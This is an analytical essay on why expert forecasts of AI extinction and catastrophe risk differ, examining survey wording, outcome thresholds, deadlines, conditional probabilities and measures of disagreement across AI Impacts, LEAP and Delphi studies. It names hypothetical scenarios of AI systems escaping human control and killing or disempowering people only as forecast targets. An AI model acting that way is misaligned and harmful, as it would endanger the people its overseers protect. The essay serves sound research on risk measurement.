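# Expert disagreement about AI risk scenarios, and what specifying the scenarios does to it

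## What experts disagree about, and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk forecasting means estimating the probability of harms from AI, up to and including human extinction. AI researchers, safety researchers and skilled generalist forecasters all do it, and their estimates differ widely. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. A quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to quartiles published by the commentator Richard Hanania. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists personal estimates from well-known people, ranging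 from under 0.01%, for the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Some of this gap is surely real; LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, do disagree. But someone who says 1% and someone who says 25% may unknowingly be answering different questions. One may be thinking of the death of every human by 2050, the other of a distant future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. A *scenario* is a written description of a possible future, or a chain of events leading to harm, to which a person can attach a probability. Its *specification* is everything the description fixes: the outcome, the date, the pathway, and the circumstances the forecaster should assume. If vague questions cause part of the spread in estimates, more specific questions should shrink it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how "shrink"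 is defined.

### Who gives the numbers

AI Impacts sends its survey to people who have published at the large machine-learning venues. They know how the systems work, but few study catastrophes. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also suspects that its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

Safety researchers study how AI could go wrong, so they know things the other groups don't. But people who looked at the danger and found it negligible mostly went into other work, so they are missing from this group. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly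 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described a small community whose premises remain hotly contested. Its warnings had gone fairly quickly from worried to alarmed and then, in the previous few weeks, to frightened about the near term, and some former skeptics had partly come round. A gap between safety researchers and the other groups measured in 2024 may therefore have widened or narrowed since.

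Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Nobody else here has a forecasting track record, but theirs covers only questions that came due within months or a few years.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median attendee chose the range from 40% to 60%, whereas the median AI researcher in the survey's 2023 round said 5%. The surveyors named at least five things that might have contributed to this tenfold gap: the audience selected itself, the populations differed, the new question added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, attendees picked a range while researchers typed a number, and AI progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Nobody knows how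 much each contributed. Comparisons between surveys usually involve several such differences, so they are weak evidence about what people disagree on.

A better design puts the same question to everyone at the same time. The most sustained attempt is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer five or six forecasting questions every month and explain their reasoning in writing, and the organizers plan to continue for at least three years. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster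 spent 90.

Self-selection is a concern here too. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of those LEAP invited and 28% of those who took part. The share of employees of top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and their headline results hardly changed. This suggests that the differences they measured had little effect on those results, though reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

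### Why nobody can score the answers yet

Forecasters normally settle their differences by recording their probabilities, waiting to see whether the event happens, and scoring each forecast against the outcome. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. It is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting exactly what she believes. LEAP pays prizes on this basis.

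None of that works for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because the date is too far away and, if humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to award the prizes.

Reaching 2101 without a catastrophe would be little evidence about which forecasts were better. Suppose one person gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by then and another gave 1%. Avoiding catastrophe was 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so it favors the lower forecast by a factor of 99/90, or 1.1. That is weaker evidence than getting heads on one toss of a coin that might be fair or two-headed, which favors the two-headed theory by a factor of 2.

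Murphy and colleagues propose instead to score the same people on questions that come due soon, and then to see whether the accurate ones hold different views about the long run. This is sensible, but skill at predicting how many work hours AI will assist in 2027 may not carry over to predicting whether AI kills everyone, and there is no way to check how good anyone is at the second kind of prediction.

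Ambiguity is a different obstacle, and one that people can reduce. Murphy and colleagues point out that when a question lacks criteria for deciding what happened, people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right. Careful drafting helps but doesn't guarantee that respondents will understand a question. LEAP's team had to drop one about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents misread it.

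Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Both statements can be true. There are no outcomes to check such estimates against, so researchers can only study how the estimates relate to each other and to the questions that produced them.

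### Different events, different circumstances, different beliefs

People can give different numbers because they picture different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" sometimes means human extinction, sometimes existential catastrophe and sometimes permanent disempowerment. The dates vary too. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within a decade. The AI Impacts question covered extinction or disempowerment and set no date. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, said in late 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. All three could be called "AI doom", but someone could consistently think that humanity will probably lose its power for good at some point and reject both Hubinger's and Christiano's shorter-term claims.

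The level of harm matters at least as much. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The definition of "catastrophic" makes this less gloomy than it sounds next to the AI Impacts survey. An outcome counted if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had intangible effects on the scale of a civilization. Many people who think extinction absurd would expect a $100 billion loss. By any given date, extinction cannot be more probable than the death of a million people, because extinction includes those deaths.

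Even when a question specifies the event as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, two people can assume different circumstances. One may assume that companies will keep building ever stronger systems much as they do now, and the other that governments will step in once things look frightening. A reader commenting on Hanania's post pointed out that some of the optimistic forecasts surely assume a ban or serious restrictions, so it makes no sense to cite them as a reason not to restrict AI. The word "unimpeded" in the Harvard question presumably encouraged respondents to assume no such restrictions. Even one person's estimate can change a lot with the circumstances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is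 rapid.

When a question leaves some circumstances unspecified, respondents can handle them in two ways, and they rarely say which they used. Some average over the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each is, which gives an overall probability of harm. Others assume the circumstances that seem natural to them, which gives a probability conditional on unstated assumptions. It is a mistake to compare one kind of answer with the other, even if both respondents are sensible.

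Finally, two people can hold different beliefs about the same fully described event. Even when both understand the outcome, date and circumstances in the same way, one may say 30% and the other 0.3%. Perhaps one thinks a highly capable machine would probably end up with goals hostile to human survival, while the other thinks killing every human would remain very hard for anyone.

Specifying a scenario can remove disagreement over events and circumstances, because these are disagreements about what the number refers to, and rewriting the question changes that. It can't remove differences in belief, because once two people are answering the same question, more careful wording gives neither a reason to change their mind, though evidence, argument, or waiting to see what happens might.

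### What stating a condition does to a gap

How much of a given gap comes from circumstances? The law of total probability gives a way to work it out. Let C be some condition, say that before 2100 someone builds AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Then

P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm given C) + P(not C) × P(harm given not C).

The overall chance of harm is the chance of harm if the condition C holds times the chance that C holds, plus the chance of harm if C fails times the chance that C fails. For simplicity, we assume for now that there is no harm without C. The second term is then zero, and the overall probability is P(C) times P(harm given C).

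Take two forecasters, A and B, in two different cases.

| | P(C) | P(harm given C) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the condition: A | 0.8 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Disagreement about the condition: B | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| Disagreement about the danger: A | 0.8 | 0.30 | 24% |
| Disagreement about the danger: B | 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.21% |

If the powerful AI exists, A and B nearly agree about how dangerous it would be, giving probabilities of 10% and 8%. But they disagree about the condition, so a survey that asks only for the overall probability gets 8% from A and 0.8% from B, a tenfold difference that looks like a clash of worldviews. They differ by a factor of 8 on the condition (0.8 against 0.1) and a factor of 1.25 on the danger (0.10 against 0.08), which multiply to ten.

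The two sides' overall estimates of the danger are 24% and 0.21%, a factor of about 114 apart. When both assume that powerful AI will exist, their estimates become 30% and 0.3%, a factor of 100 apart. The disagreement barely shrinks because both sides already expected powerful AI.

This second pattern has a real example. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half "concerned" about AI and half "skeptical", in a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the end, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the skeptics. Yet *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups nearly agreed on whether AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95%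 of economically relevant fields by then, with medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the skeptics. Dividing each group's median for catastrophe by its median for such AI gives an implied chance of catastrophe, given such AI, of about 23% for the concerned and 0.13% for the skeptics. This calculation is rough, since the median person on one question need not be the median person on the other, but a more careful one would not close a gap that large.

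These groups may have disagreed about more than danger. Their answers were about a particular kind of AI, and they had very different expectations about how long it would take to get from there to systems far beyond humans in every relevant respect. A question that assumed such systems might have brought them closer together, so what the exercise can find depends on which kind of AI the question assumes.

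The size of the gap between A's and B's overall estimates also depends on the assumption that there is no harm without the condition. If, in the case where they disagree about the condition, both instead put the chance of harm at 2% when the condition fails, A's overall estimate rises only from 8% to 8.4%. B's more than triples, from 0.8% to 2.6%, because B thinks the condition will probably fail, which gives the 2% more weight. The estimates then differ by a factor of about three instead of ten, even before anyone has stated a condition.

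Stating the condition does not settle the argument between A and B. A still thinks powerful AI is likely and B still thinks it is not, so the survey has only moved their disagreement from one question to another. Adding enough conditions to a forecast can produce any amount of agreement. If a survey has experts assume that AI exists, is hostile, has the means to do harm, and is not stopped, they will all give roughly the same very high number, and the result is uninformative. So anyone who collects P(harm given C) needs to collect P(C) as well. Stating the condition does help A and B see where they disagree. They can stop arguing about whether superhuman machines would be dangerous and start arguing about whether anyone will build them, where new evidence appears every month.

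### Measures of spread

"The experts disagree" is not a quantity. Researchers use several, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same data.

The simplest measure is the gap between group medians, such as the 20% and 0.12% above. It suits a debate between two camps, but it can miss nearly all of the disagreement when experts differ within groups rather than between them. In LEAP's first three surveys, the medians of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists hardly differed, and someone comparing only those medians could easily have reported that the experts agree. Yet forecasts within the expert panel varied widely. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of all sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less.

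The interquartile range avoids this problem by ignoring camps. It is the distance from the 25th percentile of the answers to the 75th, so it spans the middle half of respondents. For the 2024 AI researchers, it ran from 1% to 25%, or 24 percentage points. A few extreme answers can't distort it, which is usually an advantage but is also a drawback on this subject, because it leaves out nearly everyone journalists quote. Hanania notes that the top quarter of answers went up to 100%.

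The gap can also be measured as a ratio instead of in points, and for the same two quartiles the ratio is 25. The log-odds gap is close to the ratio and better behaved. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For example, 20% means odds of 0.25 and 2% means odds of about 0.0204. The log-odds gap is the difference between the natural logarithms of these odds, which is about 2.5.

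Log-odds are useful because of Bayes' rule. A piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point, so the log-odds gap between two people measures how much evidence it would take to move one to the other's position. For small probabilities, comparing odds gives nearly the same result as taking the ratio of the probabilities, but near certainty the results differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at above 95% and Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The ratio between 99.9% and 95% is only 1.05, but the odds are 999 to 1 and 19 to 1, a factor of about 53, which matters to anyone who wants to know how unlikely survival is.

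All of these compare one number per person, and a person's single best guess hides how unsure she is. Two experts whose best guesses differ by 20 points are in sharp conflict if each allows herself a margin of 2 points, and in hardly any conflict if each allows 40. The fourth measure therefore divides the total variation in two, using the law of total variance:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's means.

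Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each expert's forecast is 100. Their means are each 10 points from the average of 20%, so the variance between experts is also 100. Half of the total variance therefore comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

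Across all of LEAP's questions about a quantity, 49% of the variation in answers came from uncertainty within individual experts and 51% from disagreement between them. For each question, Murphy and colleagues asked each expert for the values that the result had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, pooled the distributions and split the variance into those two parts.

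For the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, disagreement between experts was nearly as large as individual experts' uncertainty, which is visible without any fitting. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, while the median expert's own lower and upper quartiles were 9% and 28%. Individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the total variation in forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030. Both kinds of variation grew as the experts looked further ahead, and disagreement grew faster in proportion. We can't tell from forecasts that stop in 2030 whether this continues to 2100.

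LEAP's questions came with detailed criteria for what would count, so relatively little of the 51% should stem from people picturing different events. Experts can therefore disagree a great deal even when the outcome is carefully defined. But most of the questions left circumstances open, so the split cannot separate experts who expect different economies from experts who draw different conclusions about the same economy.

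The figure also doesn't carry over to catastrophe. A person who gives a yes-or-no event a 20% probability has already expressed her uncertainty in that number, but the formula then assigns her a variance of 0.2 × 0.8. If one forecaster says 20% and another says 2%, the formula counts about 92% of the variation as individual uncertainty and only 8% as disagreement. The measure is close to useless for rare events because it almost completely hides tenfold differences like this one.

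### How a shrinking gap can hide a growing disagreement

Percentage points have a similar weakness, and a more tempting one, because surveys report in points by default.

Suppose expert A gives a 20% probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, and expert B gives 2%. Both are then asked about a more specific scenario, in which the catastrophe is caused by a pathogen that an AI system designed. Every catastrophe of that kind is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so neither estimate can rise. If A's estimate falls to 2% and B's to 0.02%, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to just under 2. Someone could then claim that the more precise scenario had eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the disagreement, even though A's estimate has gone from 10 times B's to 100 times B's.

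Meanwhile, the ratio between their estimates rose from 10 to 100, because A thinks the pathogen route accounts for a tenth of the danger and B thinks it accounts for a hundredth. The added detail exposed a further disagreement, which is hard to see in percentage points because any two probabilities close to zero differ by only a few points.

| Estimates of A and B | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
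|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway added, before: 20% and 2% | 18 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Pathway added, after: 2% and 0.02% | 2.0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Disagreement about the condition, before stating it: 8% and 0.8% | 7.2 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Disagreement about the condition, after: 10% and 8% | 2 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| Disagreement about the danger, before stating it: 24% and 0.21% | 23.8 | 114 | 5.0 |
| Disagreement about the danger, after: 30% and 0.3% | 29.7 | 100 | 5.0 |

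The gap in points can also mislead by growing. When A and B disagree about the danger, stating the condition widens the gap from about 24 points to about 30, only because both estimates rise. Their views haven't moved apart, and the log-odds gap correctly stays the same. If they disagree about the condition instead, stating it shrinks the gap on every measure, which reflects a real narrowing of the conditional estimates.

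Log-odds are not always the better measure. They break down if anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as some people do. They also count the step from 0.001% to 0.0001% as about the same size as the step from 10% to 1%, and it is doubtful that anyone can tell the first two apart by introspection. Percentage points are often the right unit for decisions, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability. Going from 2% to 20% adds far more expected deaths than going from 0.02% to 2%. Sometimes the difference doesn't matter in either unit. Another of Hanania's readers remarked that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

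The safest practice is to publish the experts' estimates from before and after the change in wording, with the gap between experts each time given both in percentage points and as a ratio or difference in log-odds. If both measures fall, the new wording has brought the answers closer together. If the gap in points falls but the ratio rises, the more likely explanation is that the new wording describes a rarer event.

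## Defining the outcome and the date

The easiest part of a scenario to specify is the event itself, meaning what has to happen and by when. Decision analysts check this description with the *clarity test*, which Ronald Howard of Stanford University helped to make standard. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but refuses to guess what anybody meant. The description passes if she could say whether the event happened without first asking about the wording.

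"AI catastrophe" is too vague for the clairvoyant to judge, and so are most of the warnings that reach the news. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The clairvoyant would need to know how much harm is catastrophic, who has to lose control of what, and whether the very near term lasts six months or five years. Christiano was giving a warning and had no reason to word it like a survey question, but nobody could put a probability on it without settling all three.

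### From a phrase to a question

Each draft below deals with the clairvoyant's complaint about the draft above it.

| Draft | What the clairvoyant still has to ask |
|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe happens. | How bad is a catastrophe? |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity. | By when, and over how long? |
| Within some five-year period that ends before January 1, 2051, AI kills more than 10% of the people who were alive at its start. | What does it take for AI to have killed someone? |
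| The same, but a death counts only if an AI system carried out the lethal act without a person ordering it, or if the killers used a weapon that an AI system designed. | What if people designed the weapon with an AI system's help? |

The definition needs the five-year period because without it, deaths from self-driving cars and prescription errors could add up over many decades until they passed 10% of some year's population, which is not what people mean by a catastrophe. The definition also has to attribute the deaths to AI. Nearly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years anyway, so if a draft said only that more than 10% "die", AI would need to kill only about another 6%. "By 2050" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the start of that year or the end of it.

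Causation is the hardest part of the outcome to define. Suppose two states go to war because each fears that the other is about to build a decisive AI system, and a billion people die. The clairvoyant knows everything about this war, but she still can't say whether AI caused it, because people can disagree about what "caused" means. The common test, "would not have happened without AI", helps less than it seems to, because it depends on a history that never took place, and by 2050 AI may play some part in almost everything that happens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants in the LEAP survey found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI at all. The definition works better if it lists the qualifying acts, as the last draft does.

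That draft still leaves some cases unclear, and so would the next one. The writer can reasonably stop when the remaining unclear cases are too unlikely to change anyone's answer. AI-assisted weapon design is still too likely to leave unclear, since most weapon designers will presumably use AI by then, so the writer needs at least one more draft.

A question can pass the test without covering the original worry. For example, one could replace "irreversible loss of control" with "a government orders the shutdown of an AI system, and the system is still running a year later". That is reasonably clear, but it leaves out a future in which people hand over one decision after another to AI systems and no government ever orders a shutdown.

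A small version of this problem arose in LEAP in 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, and on June 12 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both, so the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive didn't count. The criterion settled the case, but someone who only wanted to know whether governments will step in would surely have counted the directive.

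### What a date does to the numbers

A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three of the estimates researchers gave in September 2026 for the probability of human extinction. Evan Hubinger put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

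The estimates of 10, 50 and 70 can't all be ranked together, because Irving's has no date. Extinction at any time includes extinction within ten years, so his estimate is only an upper limit on any he would give for ten years, and he may agree with Hubinger exactly.

The other two have dates, which makes a rough conversion possible. If the risk were the same every year, a probability p over n years would correspond to an annual risk of

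1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

Hubinger's 10% over ten years comes to about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% over three years comes to about 33% a year. Matching the dates can therefore widen a gap, in this case from a factor of 7 to a factor of more than 30. The conversion doesn't measure how far apart the two are, though, because nobody thinks the risk is constant from year to year, and Williams's estimate assumes that nobody intervenes.

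Dates also change in retelling. The Los Angeles Times article on Hubinger correctly gives his horizon as the next decade, but the summary at the top of the same page gives it as "this decade", which shortens ten years to at most a little over four.

### Three wordings of one question

The AI Impacts surveys contain something close to an experiment on wording. The series began in 2016 with 352 researchers and had grown to 2,778 by 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the 2023 round, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, each participant received one of three questions:

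- the general version, on the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
- the control version, on the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome;
- the dated version, which added "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

The median answer was 5% for the general version, 10% for the control version and 5% for the dated version.

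The first two can't both be right, because the control version describes a subset of the futures in the general version and so can't be more probable. If people lose control of advanced AI and this destroys them, then AI advances have destroyed them. The general version also includes other futures, such as one where a dictator uses perfectly obedient AI to permanently disempower everyone else.

Each respondent saw only one version, so the contradiction is between groups, not within any one person's answers. It depends on the groups being alike, as they should be if the versions were assigned at random. Suppose everyone would have given the control version a probability no higher than the general one. At least half would answer 5% or less to the general version, so they would also answer 5% or less to the control version, and its median couldn't exceed 5%. Its median was higher, so unless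 the groups differed, some respondents would have given the narrower event the higher probability. Perhaps the mention of uncontrollable machines brought to mind a story that "future AI advances" did not.

The effect is probably smaller than a doubling. People answer in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across the four questions on very bad outcomes in the 2023 survey (the three above and one on the overall effects of advanced AI), between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, according to AI Impacts. If 49% of a group say 10% or more and most of the rest say 5%, the median is 5%, but if the 49% rises to 51%, the median becomes 10%.

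The question about extinction within 100 years had the same median as the one with no time limit. That is possible, since extinction within 100 years can't be more probable than extinction ever, but it makes sense only if respondents put nearly all of the danger in the next century or took little notice of the date. The fourth question, on the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", also had a median of 5%, the same as in the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

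AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similar answers as a sign that the finding is robust. That is fair for the claim that a typical AI researcher sees a non-negligible chance of something terrible, but the similarity is much less reassuring about the probability of a particular terrible outcome. If people give about the same number whatever the event and the deadline, they may be reporting a general level of worry, in which case describing the event better won't change the number much.

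News articles mix the versions together. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% comes from the general version, but the loss of control comes from the version with a median of 10%. The article also leaves out disempowerment. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the following round, presents 1,489 answers as replies to one question. Portfolio explains that 1,489 is the total number of people who answered the three versions.

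AI Impacts ran the following round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general version, the median doubled from 5% to 10% in about a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median makes the change in opinion look larger because it had just crossed from one popular answer to the next. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more.

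The results differ again when the question is about worry instead of probability. In the same round, 46% of researchers thought that powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Portfolio notes that this doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still name deepfakes as her main concern.

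### Every task, every occupation

Wording has a much larger effect on a question about timing in the same surveys. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation will be automatable. In the December 2024 round, forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

An occupation is made of tasks, and coordinating them is itself a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do everything a surgeon or a plumber does. The occupations date should therefore be no later than the tasks date, but it was 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though they suspect that the definitions and the way they asked the questions contribute.

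The gap appeared in more than one survey round. In 2016, the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks was 45 years away, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a median of 100 years for the full automation of labor. In 2023, the two dates were 2047 and 2116.

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT, the forecast date for tasks moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date by about three times as much. Someone who quotes the tasks date and someone who quotes the occupations date will seem to hold opposite views of the technology, though both may be quoting forecasts made by the same profession in the same month.

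One response is to merge the two questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests a summary that gives full automation of tasks or occupations a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is better than quoting only the more striking date, but readers will take the 55-year range as uncertainty about AI, when some of it comes from pooling two sets of answers that contradict each other. Anyone who writes "once AI can do all human work" into a scenario should decide whether that means all tasks or all occupations before collecting probabilities.

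### Wording or people

AI Impacts could compare wordings because it put them to the same population in the same month. The Harvard survey put a modified form of the general version to a different population, so the gap between its answers and the researchers' mixes two effects. With H for the Harvard audience and R for the researchers, the difference splits like this:

H(new question) − R(old question) = [H(new question) − R(new question)] + [R(new question) − R(old question)].

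The first bracket is the effect of asking different people, and the second is the effect of asking a different question. Both contain R(new question), the answer AI researchers would have given to the Harvard version. Nobody asked them that version, so the two effects could account for the gap in any proportion.

Even the size of the gap depends on whether we compare medians or means. The Harvard median was ten times the researchers' median, but the Harvard mean of 50.5% was only about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%. A minority of researchers gave very high numbers, which raised their mean much more than their median.

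*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also offers a cleaner comparison, between the same people's answers to the same question before and after the event. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote both the study and the book he was there to discuss, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 moved up by at least one range, 6 moved down and 54 did not change. The mean rose by 6 points. Because the wording and the sample were the same both times, the change comes from the hour in between, whether from the arguments or, as the study acknowledges, from social pressure. Of the ten attendees who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

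Researchers can test how a new definition affects survey answers by giving both wordings to the same people, as in this design, or by randomly splitting one group between the wordings, as in the AI Impacts design.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

The outcome threshold is the level of harm at which the event counts as having happened, and it varies widely between surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the study in which 272 experts put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity. An outcome could reach the top level, "catastrophic", through deaths, financial losses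 or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had the highest mean probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030, at 21.5%.

A clairvoyant would have trouble judging whether some of these outcomes had occurred. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, or pictured different routes to the same level of harm. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule may belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, which casts doubt on the equivalences between harms. They give $10 billion as the upper limit of "severe" and $100 billion as the lower limit of "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss fits neither category. They warn that small changes to these anchors could push individual risks across the 10% line, so the headline count of "18 of 24" depends heavily on where the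 anchors are set.

One reason to run a Delphi study is to reduce disagreement between experts. Saeri and colleagues expect some of that disagreement to be artificial, caused by misunderstood definitions, and expect revision to remove it. Their headline probabilities can't show whether three rounds brought the experts closer together, because they are averages. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, which runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the precision of the average and would shrink with a larger panel even if its members disagreed as much as ever. To check for convergence, we would need to compare the variance between experts in each round. We would also need to examine their written reasons, since people can converge by correcting a misreading or by moving toward the group's view.

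There is some evidence that the experts still disagreed a lot. When they named their top three concerns, the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That is about twice the 12.5% expected if each expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random. But a top concern reflects what a person cares about as well as what she expects, so this is only indirect evidence about probabilities.

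LEAP used a far lower threshold. In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Many airliner crashes kill more than 50 people. The Delphi study paired the same $100 billion with a million deaths, so in at least one of these definitions the death and damage thresholds are far from equally severe.

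Surprisingly, superforecasters gave a higher probability than AI experts on this question, although they have usually given much lower probabilities of extinction. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and industrial accidents and software failures are common, whereas human extinction has never happened. The two answers may also be directly connected. On LEAP's question about the death of more than 10% of humanity, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before deaths reached that level. Forecasters who reason this way think a very large disaster is unlikely partly because they expect smaller ones to happen first.

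| Source | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid (experts) |
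| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |

As one would expect, most of the estimates in this table are lower for worse events and nearer deadlines. The 10% in the last row has no deadline and includes futures in which nobody dies, which is why it looks out of place.

The first two rows also conflict, though less obviously. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying their 62% for 2050 by a quarter gives about 16% by 2031. Yet the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to something that sounds much worse, by an earlier date, from just one of its 24 risks. Some of the gap may be statistical, because the product of two medians is a crude figure and means tend to exceed medians when a few people give high answers. The Delphi figure also assumed that nobody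 adds safeguards against AI. But the most likely cause is the third part of the Delphi definition. Unlike LEAP's definition, it allows an expert who believes that AI is already ruining democracy or privacy to rate the harm "catastrophic" even if there are no deaths or financial losses.

### One threshold, six forecasters

In 2024, members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record in competitions, made estimates using the same threshold and deadline. For each calamity on a list, they estimated the chance that it would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the following ten. Deaths per year is among the clearest thresholds a forecast can use.

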